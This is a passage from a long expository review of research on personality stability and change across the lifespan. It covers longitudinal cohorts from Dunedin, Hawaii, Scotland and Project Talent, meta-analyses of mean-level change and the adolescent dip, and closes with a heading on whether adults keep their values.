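The retest interval is an obvious possible explanation, because it strongly affects correlations. A meta-analysis has to adjust for it statistically, and if studies of older people use different intervals from studies of younger people, the adjustment may hide a real trend or create a false one. But the interval can't explain the peak in the panels, because Seifert and colleagues found the same shape at all three intervals.

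Drop-out better explains why a study might find no decline in stability in old age. Seifert and colleagues found that changes in health accounted for the fall in stability among older people. An outgoing person who falls ill may withdraw, for instance, and then rank below a healthy neighbour who was once less outgoing. People who become seriously ill are also less likely to complete the next questionnaire, so a study that analyses only those who complete every round will underestimate the change.

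A made-up example shows how much dropout can raise the correlation. Of 100 people aged 70, 80 stay healthy and have a retest correlation of .75, while 20 fall ill and have a retest correlation of .35. If the two groups have the same average and spread on both occasions, the correlation for everyone is the weighted average, .67. If half of the sick people drop out, it rises to .71. If all of them drop out, it rises to .75, and a researcher would conclude that people of 70 are as stable as healthy people in middle age.

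Meta-analyses can also blur a peak because they often describe each sample by its average age. A sample with an average age of 50 may include people of 30 and of 70, and its single correlation then mixes stability at the peak with the lower stability on either side. Seifert and colleagues estimated stability separately at each age, giving most weight to the people closest to that age. With samples of this size, this technique can detect a gentle curve that pooled averages would flatten.

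Estimates of stability also depend on the measure. Bleidorn and colleagues found that narrow traits, such as orderliness, are less stable than broad ones, such as conscientiousness, and that measures of maladaptive traits are less stable than measures of ordinary ones. *Nuanced HEXACO*, a meta-analysis based on a questionnaire with six broad traits instead of five, reports retest correlations for single questions, which ranged from .38 to .78 with a median of .57. In the study of risk-taking, reliability was .61 for self-reports and only .25 for behavioural tests. If researchers tend to use different measures at different ages, a pooled curve will partly reflect their choices. The panels avoid this by asking everyone the same questions, though very short tests have more measurement error.

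Measurement error needs to be corrected separately at each age. If older people in poor health answer less carefully, their observed correlations will fall even if their personalities haven't changed, and a single correction for all ages would leave that false decline in place. Illness could plausibly affect both personality and the quality of the answers, so a link between health and falling correlations alone doesn't show how much of the fall comes from changes in personality and how much from less careful answers.

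Stability probably declines in old age, because the panels include many older people and drop-out would tend to hide a decline, not create one. It is less certain whether stability still rises between 25 and 50. The 2000 analysis and the panels suggest that it does, but the larger and newer meta-analysis suggests that any rise is small.

The dispute has little bearing on how much of a ten-year-old's character remains at forty, because everyone agrees about the years up to 25, when people's rankings change most. The bigger problem is that pooled curves mostly combine data from short periods of different people's lives. Fraley and Roberts had no interval longer than thirty years, so their long-run correlations are extrapolations. Testing those correlations requires assessing the same children again in middle or old age.

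## Studies that followed the same children for decades

Very few research teams have assessed the same people as children and again decades later. Most of these teams relied on old records made for other purposes, so their childhood data were limited to what teachers had written down. They also had to find the children again as adults. Most of the evidence comes from four groups of people, in New Zealand, Hawaii, Scotland and the mainland United States.

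### From age 3 to 26 in Dunedin

In the New Zealand city of Dunedin, researchers recruited 1,037 three-year-olds, 91% of the children born there within a year. An examiner who knew nothing about a child's past gave the child 90 minutes of developmental tests, then rated 22 aspects of their behaviour. The researchers used a statistical procedure to group similar children, which produced five types.

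*Children's Behavioral Styles at Age 3 Are Linked to Their Adult Personality* (Caspi, Harrington and colleagues, 2003) reports what the children were like at 26. Of the 1,019 still alive, 980 took part, an exceptionally high share after 23 years. They described themselves in a questionnaire, and each named a friend, partner or relative to rate them on the Big Five. The table gives the clearest differences, in standard deviations from the whole group's average.

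| Type at age 3 | Behaviour with the examiner | Self-description at 26 | Friend's or relative's description at 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercontrolled (10%) | restless, impulsive, moody | feels mistreated +.34 | conscientiousness −.35, agreeableness −.34, openness −.34, neuroticism +.30 |
| Inhibited (8%) | shy, fearful, easily upset | avoids danger +.42, likes to lead −.31 | extraversion −.23 |
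| Confident (28%) | friendly, eager to explore | likes to lead +.16, conventional −.17 | extraversion +.13 |
| Reserved (15%) | timid, but able to work on the tasks | ambitious −.20 | openness −.18 |
| Well-adjusted (40%) | self-controlled, at ease | close to average throughout | openness +.13 |

A gap of a third of a standard deviation leaves a lot of overlap. If the undercontrolled group's scores spread as widely as everyone else's, about 36% of them were more conscientious at 26 than the average participant, compared with the 50% expected if there were no link to early behaviour. The two types with the largest gaps also make up less than a fifth of the children. The five types together account for 1% to 3% of the variance in the ratings by friends and relatives (calculated from the published test statistics), which is equivalent to correlations of about .10 to .16.

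These links are small, but one person's outlook can't explain them, because the examiner, the adult participant and the friend in the Dunedin study were three different people. Many studies instead ask the same mother about her child year after year, and a mother who tends to see problems will report them at every age. The links also hadn't faded between 18 and 26. Caspi and colleagues compared each type's average scores at those two ages, and 58 of the 65 averages had moved by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

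The main weakness is that the children were first measured in a single session with a stranger. The team found no record of how reliable the examiners' ratings were. They had raters assess 83 other four-year-olds in the same way and found agreement of .7 to .9, which shows only that the original ratings could have been reliable. Raters can also agree that a child is fretful when the child is just tired that day. Such random error would make the measured links weaker than the true ones.

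### Hawaiian schoolchildren forty years later

Between 1959 and 1967, teachers on the islands of Oahu and Kauai assessed 2,418 elementary-school children, most of them aged 6 to 12. The archive entry for *The Hawaii Personality and Health Cohort, 1959-1967* lists 88 teachers. Edmonds, Côté and Hampson (2015), in *Childhood Conscientiousness and Leukocyte Telomere Length 40 Years Later in Adult Women*, describe how each teacher received a list of the pupils' names at the end of the school year, along with definitions of characteristics such as "planful" and "persevering". For each characteristic, the teacher had to sort the whole class into nine steps, each with a fixed number of places, and most of the places were in the middle steps.

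This kept teachers from giving everyone good marks. It also meant that a child's score depended on the rest of the class, so a fairly careful child in a very careful class would have scored as average.

Researchers started looking for the pupils in 1998 and eventually located 84% of them. *A First Large Cohort Study of Personality Trait Stability* (Hampson and Goldberg, 2006) compared the teachers' ratings of 799 pupils with the pupils' self-ratings in midlife.

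| Trait | Correlation over 40 years | Chance of staying in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .29 | 59% |
| Conscientiousness | .25 | 58% |
| Openness | .16 | 55% |
| Agreeableness | .08 | 53% |
| Neuroticism | .00 | 50% |

Much of the loss in correlation happened early. Among children rated twice within one to three years, the two ratings correlated at only .22 to .53, compared with .70 to .79 for repeated tests of the adults. Conscientiousness had the highest of these childhood correlations, yet it fell from 1 to .53 in one year and then to .25 over roughly the next four decades.

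Correcting for unreliability raises the forty-year figure. With .53 as the reliability in childhood and .79, the top of the adult range, as the reliability in midlife, the calculation is

.25 / √(.53 × .79) = .25 / .647 ≈ .39

and the chance of staying in the upper half goes from 58% to 63%.

Correcting the correlation to .39 relies on the .53 agreement between ratings a year apart, and so counts every difference between those ratings as error, although some children must really have become more careful in that year. Using the agreement among a teacher's answers about the same child, which was .77, gives a correlation of .32 instead. But a teacher who misjudges a child will probably do so consistently, and this method counts that misjudgement as accurate. The best estimate is likely between .32 and .39.

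The adults might also have rated themselves inaccurately, so Edmonds, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Personality Stability from Childhood to Midlife*, had interviewers rate the adults' traits using a structured interview. The interviewers' ratings agreed only modestly with the adults' self-ratings, but the teachers' childhood ratings predicted both about equally well overall. For two traits, the teachers' ratings correlated more strongly with the interviewers' ratings than with the self-ratings (.19 versus .08 for agreeableness and .24 versus .16 for openness). Self-ratings of agreeableness may be less accurate than an outsider's because nearly everyone likes to think of themselves as kind.

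Neuroticism showed no stability by any method, and correcting for unreliable measurement does not change a correlation of zero. This is possibly because teachers can see whether a pupil finishes the work but may not notice that a quiet pupil is worried. The Dunedin results suggest that childhood behaviour does have some bearing on adult neuroticism, because friends and relatives rated the undercontrolled children as clearly more tense and anxious at 26.

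The teachers' ratings of conscientiousness predicted how much education the children would get and how healthy they would be at about age 51. In a small sample of women, those rated highest also had longer telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten with age, than those rated lowest. These results are better evidence that the ratings measured something important than that conscientiousness is stable, since a careful child may get a good education and keep its benefits even if the carefulness fades.

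### Scottish pupils at 77

In 1947 nearly all Scottish schoolchildren born in 1936 took an intelligence test. Researchers chose 1,208 of them for closer study, those born on the first day of every second month. When these children were about 14, their teachers rated them on six characteristics, using one five-point question for each.

In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) traced the survivors. By 2012, 417 had died, and others had emigrated or could not be found. The team invited 635 people, and 174 filled in a questionnaire that included the same six questions. They also asked someone who knew them well to answer the questions about them. The analysis left out three people with dementia.

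The study spanned 63 years, the longest interval in any study the researchers knew of. They had expected small to moderate stability. The first two columns of figures show the results.

| Characteristic | Teacher at 14 and self at 77 | Teacher at 14 and other person at 77 | Self and other person, both at 77 | Model that allows for raters' habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | .02 | .01 | .48 | −.05 |
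| Perseverance | −.05 | −.03 | .44 | .05 |
| Stability of moods | .12 | .12 | .26 | .26 |
| Conscientiousness | −.01 | .12 | .39 | .22 |
| Originality | .11 | .04 | .35 | .13 |
| Desire to excel | −.01 | −.14 | .41 | −.16 |
| Dependability (all six combined) | −.04 | −.02 | .48 | |

With about 170 people, chance alone will often produce correlations of up to .15 in either direction, and all the figures in those two columns are within that range.

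The last column comes from a model designed to correct for the halo effect, in which a rater who thinks well of someone rates them highly on everything. Teachers may do this for pupils, and people may do it for themselves or a spouse. The model includes a common factor for each set of six ratings to absorb this general favour. It then treats what the two ratings of moods at 77 still have in common as the person's real standing at that age, and estimates how well the teacher's rating of moods predicts it.

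For stability of moods, the coefficient between adolescence and old age was .26 (95% confidence interval .02 to .50). This was the only significant result of the six, and six independent tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The same model produced −.16 for desire to excel, which would mean that more ambitious teenagers tend to become less ambitious pensioners, and that is hard to believe.

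Harris and colleagues also suspect intelligence was involved. When they removed the influence of childhood IQ from the teachers' marks, the simple correlation with self-rated moods fell from .12 to .01. Intelligent children may have become calmer adults because they were better at keeping out of trouble. The .26 is therefore weak evidence that moodiness itself lasts sixty years.

### American students who described themselves twice

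In Damian and colleagues' study of fifty-year stability, the same people gave the ratings both times. It uses data from Project Talent, a survey that tested American high-school students in 1960. The students rated themselves on ten traits, including calmness, tidiness and leadership, and 1,795 of them did so again at about 66.

The average correlation was .23, or .31 after correction for measurement error. These figures imply an average reliability of about .74. Someone who starts in the upper half has a 57% chance of staying there if the correlation is .23, and a 60% chance if it is .31.

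Damian and colleagues also compared the pattern of each person's ten scores at the two ages. Profile stability averaged .37, which is higher than the rank-order figure, but much of it could arise because people's profiles resemble each other. Students' profiles correlated on average at .51 with the typical profile in adolescence and at .62 in old age. If people had nothing else in common with their younger selves, and the typical profile stayed the same, this resemblance alone would produce a profile stability of about .51 × .62, or .32.

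To correct for this, the team subtracted the group's average on each trait before comparing the profiles. The remaining pattern, which showed how each person differed from others, had a stability of only .17. Most of the similarity between a person's profile as a teenager and as a pensioner came from what people have in common in general.

The study's weak point is its estimate of measurement error. The researchers had no short-term retest of the original students, so they used other samples, and the one that took the test twice had only 38 people. This affects the .31 but not the .23. The study also used self-ratings both times, so lasting habits in how people answer questionnaires could be mistaken for a stable personality.

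### When a different person does the rating

A child of six can't fill in an adult questionnaire, so nearly every study that starts in childhood has to begin with ratings by a teacher, parent or examiner. Decades later, the original rater usually can't be reached, and the participants describe themselves. The correlation between the childhood and adult ratings therefore reflects both how much the person has changed and how much the two raters would have disagreed about the same person on the same day.

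Using a different rater lowers correlations substantially. In one study that Harris and colleagues cite, adults' self-ratings on the Big Five correlated at .34 to .48 with their friends' ratings and at .49 to .61 with their spouses' ratings. None of that disagreement comes from the passage of time. A study that switches raters might therefore find a correlation of only about .5 even among people whose personalities never changed.

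The Hawaii study did not ask the children to rate their own conscientiousness, so their agreement with their teachers has to be guessed. Agreement between adults and their friends suggests a correlation of .45. If that guess is right, .45 is the highest correlation the study could have found after forty years, and the .25 it did find is 56% of that maximum. This is higher than the .39 that comes from correcting for unreliability. Teachers and young pupils may agree less than adults and their friends do, in which case the trait would be even more stable.

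Using the same kind of rater throughout can make personality look more stable than it is. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* (2026) compares ratings of the same pupils in successive rounds. For boys' extraversion, teachers' ratings correlated at .83 on average from one round to the next, and the boys' own ratings at .57. Teachers were more consistent on every trait except girls' neuroticism (.66 for teachers and .72 for the girls). Teachers may be good judges because they can compare each pupil with a whole class, but they may also form an opinion of a pupil early and stick to it. The correlations alone can't separate these explanations.

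The change of rater probably explains some of the difference between the Hawaiian average of .16 and Project Talent's .23. Age also contributes, because Project Talent's participants were already about 16 when the study began, and teenagers' rankings are more stable than those of small children.

### What the Scottish result leaves open

The Scottish study may have been too small, and its ratings too unreliable, to detect stability in personality between 14 and 77. Suppose the Scots were exactly as stable as the Americans, with a true correlation of .31. When two people rated the same characteristic at 77, they agreed at .39 on average. If that is a fair estimate of the reliability of a single five-point rating at both ages, the study should have found a correlation of about .31 × .39, or .12. None of the simple correlations was higher than that. The study had 171 people, but it would have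 needed about 540 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .12.

The result for the combined dependability score is harder to explain away. Agreement between the two raters was .48, so by the same reasoning, the correlation should have been .15. For self-ratings it was −.04, and the upper limit of its confidence interval was only about .11.

One likely reason is that the teachers were partly rating intelligence. Although both dependability scores came from the same six questions, the teachers' ratings correlated at almost .40 with the children's IQ, while the self-ratings at age 77 had almost no relation to it.

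Drop-out is another. Only 14% of the original pupils took part at 77, and as children they had been more intelligent and more dependable than the rest. A correlation is harder to see when people differ less from one another. If *u* is the standard deviation among those who remain, divided by the standard deviation in the full group, then a correlation of *r* in the full group shrinks to

*u* × *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

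In Scotland the variance in dependability had fallen to 82% of the original, so *u* was .91. This lowers the expected correlation only slightly, from .15 to .14. The variance in IQ had fallen much further, to 53%. That drop may have mattered more, because IQ played a large part in the teachers' marks.

Drop-out through illness can also have the opposite effect and make the people who remain look too stable, as in the panel studies of older people. Harris and colleagues tried to adjust for missing people with a method that uses everyone's adolescent ratings, including those of pupils who never came back, and the correlations hardly changed. But the method can only adjust for differences that appear in the recorded data, and nobody knows what the missing people were like at 77.

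The teachers' ratings of these pupils also predicted survival. For each standard deviation higher a child was rated on dependability at 14, the risk of death up to age 66 was 23% lower. As in Hawaii, this could be due to an early advantage that lasted longer than the trait itself. The difference in survival also helps explain the drop-out, since less dependable pupils were less likely to be alive when the team tried to trace them.

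Other long studies have found more stability. Harris and colleagues cite one from 1986 that followed children aged 5 to 7 until they were 55 to 62 and found correlations of .16 to .38 on six dimensions of personality. The Scottish study is good evidence against a strong link between a teacher's brief impression at 14 and a person's character at 77, but it could easily have missed a weak link of the size found elsewhere, at least for the individual characteristics. Harris and colleagues conclude that personality changes gradually throughout life and by old age may be quite different from what it was in childhood.

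### One disposition, different behaviour

Even if raters were reliable and no participants dropped out, shyness would still be hard to track over decades, because a shy toddler behaves quite differently from a shy adult. Psychologists call it heterotypic continuity when a disposition lasts but the behaviour that expresses it changes.

In *On the Contextual Independence of Personality*, Nave and colleagues (2010) tested whether childhood personality predicted adult behaviour in the Hawaiian group. Trained coders watched video recordings of 144 of the adults being interviewed in a medical clinic and described how they behaved. Children whose teachers had called them verbally fluent, meaning that they talked without restraint, behaved in a dominant and socially skilled way in middle age. Impulsive children had become adults who talked a lot and loudly. Those who had tended to belittle themselves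 came across as insecure and humble. The coders' descriptions didn't depend on what the adults thought of themselves, so they are better evidence of lasting behaviour than a questionnaire would be, although they cover only a small part of the group.

With heterotypic continuity, researchers can explain almost any link after the fact. If restless toddlers had grown up to be unusually calm, someone might have said that they had learned early to control themselves. One safeguard is to count the links. In the Dunedin study, the five types differed significantly on five of the ten self-reported traits and on all five traits that friends and relatives rated. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference among fifteen traits, on average. The types are therefore very likely related to adult personality, although this doesn't prove that each link has been explained correctly.

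Hampson and Goldberg used canonical analysis, which searches for the combination of childhood traits that best matches some combination of adult traits. They found continuity in two broad dimensions as well as in the Big Five. The method can find links that a trait-by-trait comparison misses, but it cannot establish whether a childhood trait and an adult trait are the same thing.

A better solution is to measure people in both ways at the same age. Ringwald and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Temperament and Personality Traits from Late Childhood to Adulthood*, did this with 674 young people of Mexican origin in California. The participants took a temperament test between the ages of 10 and 16 and a Big Five test between 14 and 26, so they took both at 14 and 16. The temperament test measured negative emotionality (a tendency to become upset), surgency (a lively and outgoing manner), affiliation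 (a desire for closeness to others) and effortful control (the ability to restrain impulses, direct attention and keep working towards a goal).

The researchers used both tests at 14 and 16, so they could see how scores on effortful control corresponded to scores on conscientiousness and estimate a single trait underlying both. They could then follow that trait back to 10, when only the temperament test was available, and forward to 26, when only the Big Five test was. They paired negative emotionality with neuroticism, surgency with extraversion, and affiliation with agreeableness in the same way. Openness has no counterpart among the four temperament traits.

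The joint traits fitted the data, which supports the idea that the child's temperament and the adult's personality are different expressions of the same dispositions. Rank-order stability was consistent from age 10 to 26 for all four. The links between temperament traits and Big Five traits at 26 were strongest where the two were similar in meaning. The exception was effortful control, which predicted every Big Five trait except extraversion. Children with good self-control seem to have had a general advantage in growing up, beyond becoming conscientious adults.

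Temperament began to predict adult traits only between the ages of 12 and 14, whereas in Dunedin 90 minutes of observation at age 3 were enough. The two findings are compatible if the early links are as weak as the Dunedin figures suggest, because a study of 674 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .11 and will often miss anything smaller. Some stability was already present at age 10. *The development of effortful control from late childhood to young adulthood*, which uses the same 674 young people, reports a correlation of .47 between effortful control at 10 and at 19. That study combined the reports of parents and children and measured the same temperament trait at both ages, and both choices make stability easier to detect.

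Nobody took both tests before age 14, so the joint traits at 10 depend on the assumption that the temperament questions meant the same thing at 10 and 14. Dewitte and colleagues found that activity and shyness were separate dimensions of temperament in middle childhood, so a child could be both very active and very shy, but that by late childhood they had merged into a single dimension of active sociability. A joint trait for children younger than 10 would have to allow for such changes in structure, which cannot be detected by giving the same children both tests at 14.

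## How average personality changes with age

A stable ranking leaves open whether people as a group become calmer or more careful as they get older.

### The maturity principle

*Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, 2006) pooled 92 samples from longitudinal studies. It expressed each change in a group's average in standard deviations, so that results from different questionnaires could be compared, and sorted the changes by age. Adding up the changes from successive age periods gives an estimate of change over a whole life, even if no single study covers one.

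Conscientiousness, emotional stability and social dominance (the assertive side of extraversion) rose, mostly between ages 20 and 40. Social vitality (the sociable side of extraversion) and openness rose in adolescence and fell in old age. Agreeableness changed only in old age. Four of these six trait categories still changed significantly in middle and old age, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that personality stops changing at thirty.

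On average, adults become more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable with age. Psychologists call this main pattern the maturity principle. Agreeableness fits it least well in the 2006 results, because it hardly changed in the years when conscientiousness and emotional stability rose most.

The newer meta-analysis by Bleidorn and colleagues, which found little further rise in rank-order stability after 25, also pooled average changes from 276 samples with 242,542 people. The total change over a lifetime was slightly smaller than in the 2006 meta-analysis, but the increase in emotional stability was larger and more consistent. Seifert, Rohrer and Schmukle (2023), in *Using Within-Person Change in Three Large Panel Studies*, put the changes in the two meta-analyses at about 0.5 to 1 standard deviation. Project Talent's average change of half a standard deviation over fifty years is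 at the bottom of that range.

Changes of this size are hard to detect in a short study. *The black box of meta analysis personality change* (2019), a post on Replication Index, notes that half a standard deviation over forty years is only about 0.12 standard deviations per decade. If scores correlate at .70 between the two measurements, a ten-year study needs about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such a change, and a five-year study needs about 1,200. The post concludes that short studies pieced together can't support claims about change throughout adulthood. Pooling them reduces chance errors, but it can't remove the effect of using different people and questionnaires at different ages.

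Large panels avoid some of these problems. Wright and colleagues combined data from eight panels covering 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, and estimated the average of each trait at every age from 15 to 90. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their estimates. The percentages assume that scores are normally distributed and have the same spread at both ages.

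| Trait | Change from 15 to 90, in standard deviations | Average per decade | Share of 90-year-olds above the average 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | −0.10 | 22% |
| Openness | −0.54 | −0.07 | 29% |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | +0.06 | 69% |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | −0.05 | 34% |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | +0.03 | 59% |

The three traits in the maturity principle all moved in the expected direction, but extraversion and openness, which the principle leaves out, changed more. The averages per decade also obscure much of the variation between single years of age. For conscientiousness, the difference from one year of age to the next ranged from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.11.

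### The dip in adolescence

Children mature unevenly. In a 2011 online survey of more than 1.2 million people aged 10 to 65, conscientiousness and agreeableness were lower in early adolescence than just before or after it. The disruption hypothesis holds that adolescence temporarily interrupts maturation. One explanation is that puberty increases the desire for excitement before the brain systems for self-control have developed enough to manage it. Teenagers also face new demands just as they start to set boundaries with their parents, which may make them less agreeable.

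In *Personality From Age 10 to 16 years*, Steinsbekk, Wichstrøm and von Soest (2025) followed the same 805 young people from the Norwegian city of Trondheim over time, whereas a one-time survey compares different children. The participants rated themselves at about 10, 12, 14 and 16 (nearly 17 in the last round). The table shows the average changes in points on a five-point scale, with statistically significant changes in bold.

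| | 10 to 12 | 12 to 14 | 14 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, girls | +0.05 | **−0.10** | −0.05 |
| Conscientiousness, boys | 0.00 | **−0.09** | **−0.09** |
| Agreeableness, girls | −0.05 | **−0.10** | **−0.06** |
| Agreeableness, boys | −0.05 | **−0.12** | **−0.09** |
| Neuroticism, girls | −0.08 | **+0.14** | **+0.22** |
| Neuroticism, boys | **−0.12** | −0.06 | +0.06 |

The falls in conscientiousness between 12 and 16 are small, equivalent to answering one step lower on one or two of the nine questions. Self-discipline accounted for the drop between 12 and 14, while orderliness changed less. Girls' neuroticism rose more, by about one step on three of the eight questions, and the rise came from anxiety. Boys' neuroticism was no higher at 16 than at 12. Openness, which the disruption hypothesis doesn't cover, fell by 0.45 points among girls between 10 and 16, a larger change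 than for any trait in the table.

Ten-year-olds answered less consistently than older pupils. The reliability of the neuroticism scale was .59 at age 10 and .83 at age 16. A shift in how children understand the questions could produce a dip in average scores, but random error alone wouldn't, because it largely cancels out across several hundred children. Steinsbekk and colleagues checked for such a shift and found that the questions on conscientiousness and neuroticism worked in much the same way at all four ages, but those on agreeableness did so only partly.

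The Norwegian data end too early to show a recovery. A Belgian study that Steinsbekk and colleagues cite did find one in conscientiousness, which fell from age 10 to 15 and then rose. Other studies in their overview found that conscientiousness stayed level or rose throughout adolescence, and several found no increase in girls' neuroticism. In Bleidorn and colleagues' pooled data, most traits rose modestly between 10 and 20, and only conscientiousness dipped first. The dip in conscientiousness therefore has better support than the one in agreeableness. Because of this dip, a study that starts at 14, near the low point, will show more growth in conscientiousness by 40 than one that starts at 10.

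### From 24 to 42

*Personality development from early to middle adulthood in the general population* (Kerr, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) compared the traits of an Australian cohort of 1,943 people at ages 24 and 42, using statistical estimates for missing answers. On average, agreeableness and conscientiousness rose, while neuroticism, extraversion and openness fell. All five traits changed in the same direction as in the table for ages 15 to 90.

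In the same study, people with lasting anxiety or depression between adolescence and age 35 had the largest drop in neuroticism, 0.31 standard deviations. They had entered adulthood with higher neuroticism than the others, and it was still high at 42. People with only passing problems, or none, showed no similar decline.

Part of the drop may be a statistical effect. People with a long record of anxiety are more likely than average to have been going through a bad period at 24, so they would tend to be doing somewhat better at a second test years later even if their underlying disposition had stayed the same. Kerr and colleagues themselves suggest that the timing of maturation varies with the length of the illness. They also think people with long-term anxiety or depression may need extra support in midlife, since growing older reduced the gap without closing it.

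### What an average hides

The average level of a trait can rise even while many people's levels fall. In Roberts and DelVecchio's pooled data, the correlation between trait scores taken 6.7 years apart was .64 at about age 30, or .80 after correction for a reliability of .80. If true scores are equally spread out on both occasions, the standard deviation of people's true changes is √(2 × (1 − .80)), or 0.63. If average conscientiousness rose by 0.15 standard deviations over those years and the changes followed a bell curve, about 41% of people would still become less conscientious.

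*Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, a meta-analysis of 229 longitudinal studies with 230,492 people, measured how much personality change differs from person to person. The differences were largest in childhood and shrank in young adulthood, but they were significant at every age. They were largest for neuroticism and smallest for openness and agreeableness. They were also larger over longer intervals, and the meta-analysis presents this as evidence against set-point theories, in which people gradually return to a personal baseline after a disturbance. But a slow return could produce the same result over a few years, so the strength of this evidence depends on the length of the intervals.

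To decide whether one particular person has changed, researchers often use the reliable-change index. As in the study of Spanish pupils, it compares the person's change with the spread that measurement error alone would produce:

index = change in score / (standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability)))

The 2 is there because error affects both tests. Researchers usually count a person as changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, since error alone would put only 5% of people outside that range. With a reliability of .80, a person's score has to change by 1.24 standard deviations for the person to count as changed, which is ten times the average change in a decade according to the Replication Index post.

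*Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* applies the index to medical students between the ages of about 21 and 26. Average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, but only 14% of students increased reliably, and 1% decreased reliably. Average neuroticism fell by 0.29 standard deviations, with 19% of students decreasing reliably and 7% increasing reliably. Depending on the trait, between 74% and 96% of students showed no reliable change.

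Those last percentages can be misleading. If every student had become more agreeable by exactly 0.72 standard deviations, an index based on a reliability of .80 would detect an increase in only about 21% of them. The index counts only changes that are large relative to measurement error, so "no reliable change" often means that it's unclear whether the person changed. More people show reliable change over longer periods. In Project Talent, between 20% and 60% of the participants had changed reliably after fifty years, depending on the trait.

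### Ageing and generations

A survey that compares 20-year-olds with 60-year-olds also compares people born forty years apart, and differences between generations can be substantial. Seifert and colleagues cite a study of nearly 80% of Finnish men born between 1962 and 1976, in which average traits shifted by 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations relative to the earliest birth year. That is a large shift for fourteen years, since ageing is thought to change traits by 0.5 to 1 standard deviation over a lifetime.

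Following the same people removes differences between generations but adds another problem, because the world changes while they age. No amount of data fully separates the three influences. Suppose that a trait depends on age, the year of the survey and the year of birth:

score = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Age is the survey year minus the birth year. Suppose each additional year of age changes a score by *a*, each later birth year by *c*, and each later survey year by *p*. Adding any number to *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* gives exactly the same scores, so researchers can't tell from the data which values are right unless they assume something about one of the three.

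Seifert and colleagues analysed panels from Australia, Germany and the Netherlands with more than 48,000 people in total. They used only changes within the same person, which rules out differences between generations as an explanation, but not historical events. They also adjusted for people's tendency to give exaggerated answers the first time they take part. Traits broadly matured in younger adults. In old age, neuroticism kept falling in all three countries, but the evidence for conscientiousness and agreeableness was mixed.

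Graham, Weston and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectories of Big Five Personality Traits*, had found less favorable changes in 16 samples with over 60,000 people, most of them middle-aged or older. Conscientiousness fell on average, and neuroticism fell in early adulthood but rose again late in life. Some of the disagreement comes from the participants' ages, since a sample of older people will miss the growth in conscientiousness before 40. Seifert and colleagues also object that Graham and colleagues' model mixes changes within people with differences between them, so differences between generations may have influenced the curves. For late-life neuroticism, the within-person result is safer to rely on, though it could still reflect events in those countries during those years.

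How much a trait appears to change also depends on which questions a study asks. Seifert and colleagues found that answers to individual questions about the same trait often changed differently with age. For example, people may go to fewer parties as they get older because their health is worse or they receive fewer invitations, without becoming less extraverted in other ways.

Replication Index reports that none of the Big Five traits showed a consistent trend in the German panel over twelve years. Seifert and colleagues found moderate to large changes across the lifespan in the same panel. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a trait that changes by 0.1 standard deviations per decade would change by only 0.12 in twelve years. And if a trait rises in younger adults and falls in older ones, the average for all adults may barely change.

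### What people expect

Wright and colleagues compared findings from their eight panels with the expectations of 887 Americans, who rated how much 25 characteristics change on average between ages 15 and 90, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 11 (a lot). Average ratings for the Big Five ranged from 4.6 for extraversion to 5.9 for conscientiousness and were among the lowest of the 25 characteristics.

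People's ratings were broadly sensible, correlating at .59 with the actual changes between ages 15 and 90 for the 24 characteristics that appeared in both parts of the study. But people ranked all five traits as more stable, relative to the other characteristics, than they were in the panels. The clearest case was extraversion, which people rated as changing least of all 25 characteristics. Its average actually changed by 0.78 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 for life satisfaction and 0.22 for self-esteem. When the team used only the American panels, people still underestimated the change in three or four of the five traits, depending on the analysis.

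The comparison is relative, because a rating of 5 on the scale doesn't correspond to a particular number of standard deviations. It shows that people underestimate changes in personality compared with changes in things like self-esteem, but it can't show that they would guess too low if asked to put a number on personality change.

Wright and colleagues also added up all the rises and falls from one year of age to the next. By this measure, conscientiousness changed by 1.91 standard deviations, four times the difference between its averages at 15 and 90. This total is harder to interpret because it counts random errors in the yearly estimates as change, whether they are upward or downward. The difference between the averages at 15 and 90 is less affected by these errors, and it supports the same conclusion about extraversion.

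People may underestimate these changes because they mostly compare themselves with others their own age. Someone who was the most outgoing person in their class, and is still the most outgoing of their old friends at 60, has little reason to notice that the whole group has become quieter. People also tend to expect less change in themselves than in others. Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, asked some participants how they had changed and others how they would change in future. The first group thought they had become more open and sociable, while the second expected no further change in either trait, although both tend to decline in old age.

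## Whether adults keep their values: panel studies since 2009

Psychologists argued for decades about whether traits settle in adulthood, but most took for granted that values do. Milton Rokeach, who wrote one of the first widely used value questionnaires, thought that people form their values by young adulthood and then largely keep them. Schwartz assumed the same in his early work. Political scientists had a similar idea, the "formative years" hypothesis that old and young people differ in their values because they grew up in different times.

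The main evidence for stability was that people gave similar answers when they took a value questionnaire twice. In groups without major life changes, the correlations were around .90 over a month and .60 over two years. But these correlations don't show whether the average shifted, and two years is a small part of an adult life. Rokeach thought values could change, and he developed an intervention that changed them by showing people inconsistencies in their beliefs.

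*Stability and change in values* (Jin, 2010) pooled the longitudinal studies available at the time. People's rankings became more stable with age, and stability peaked late in emerging adulthood, the period between adolescence and full adulthood. Jin also concluded that values are more stable than personality traits. However, the four kinds of value in the analysis (intrinsic, extrinsic, social and status) are the usual categories for what people want from a job. The title of Jin and Rounds (2012), *Stability and change in work values*, specifies this narrower subject. How much people care about pay or interesting work may not change in the same way as how much they care about tradition or equality.

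### When one value rises, its opposites fall

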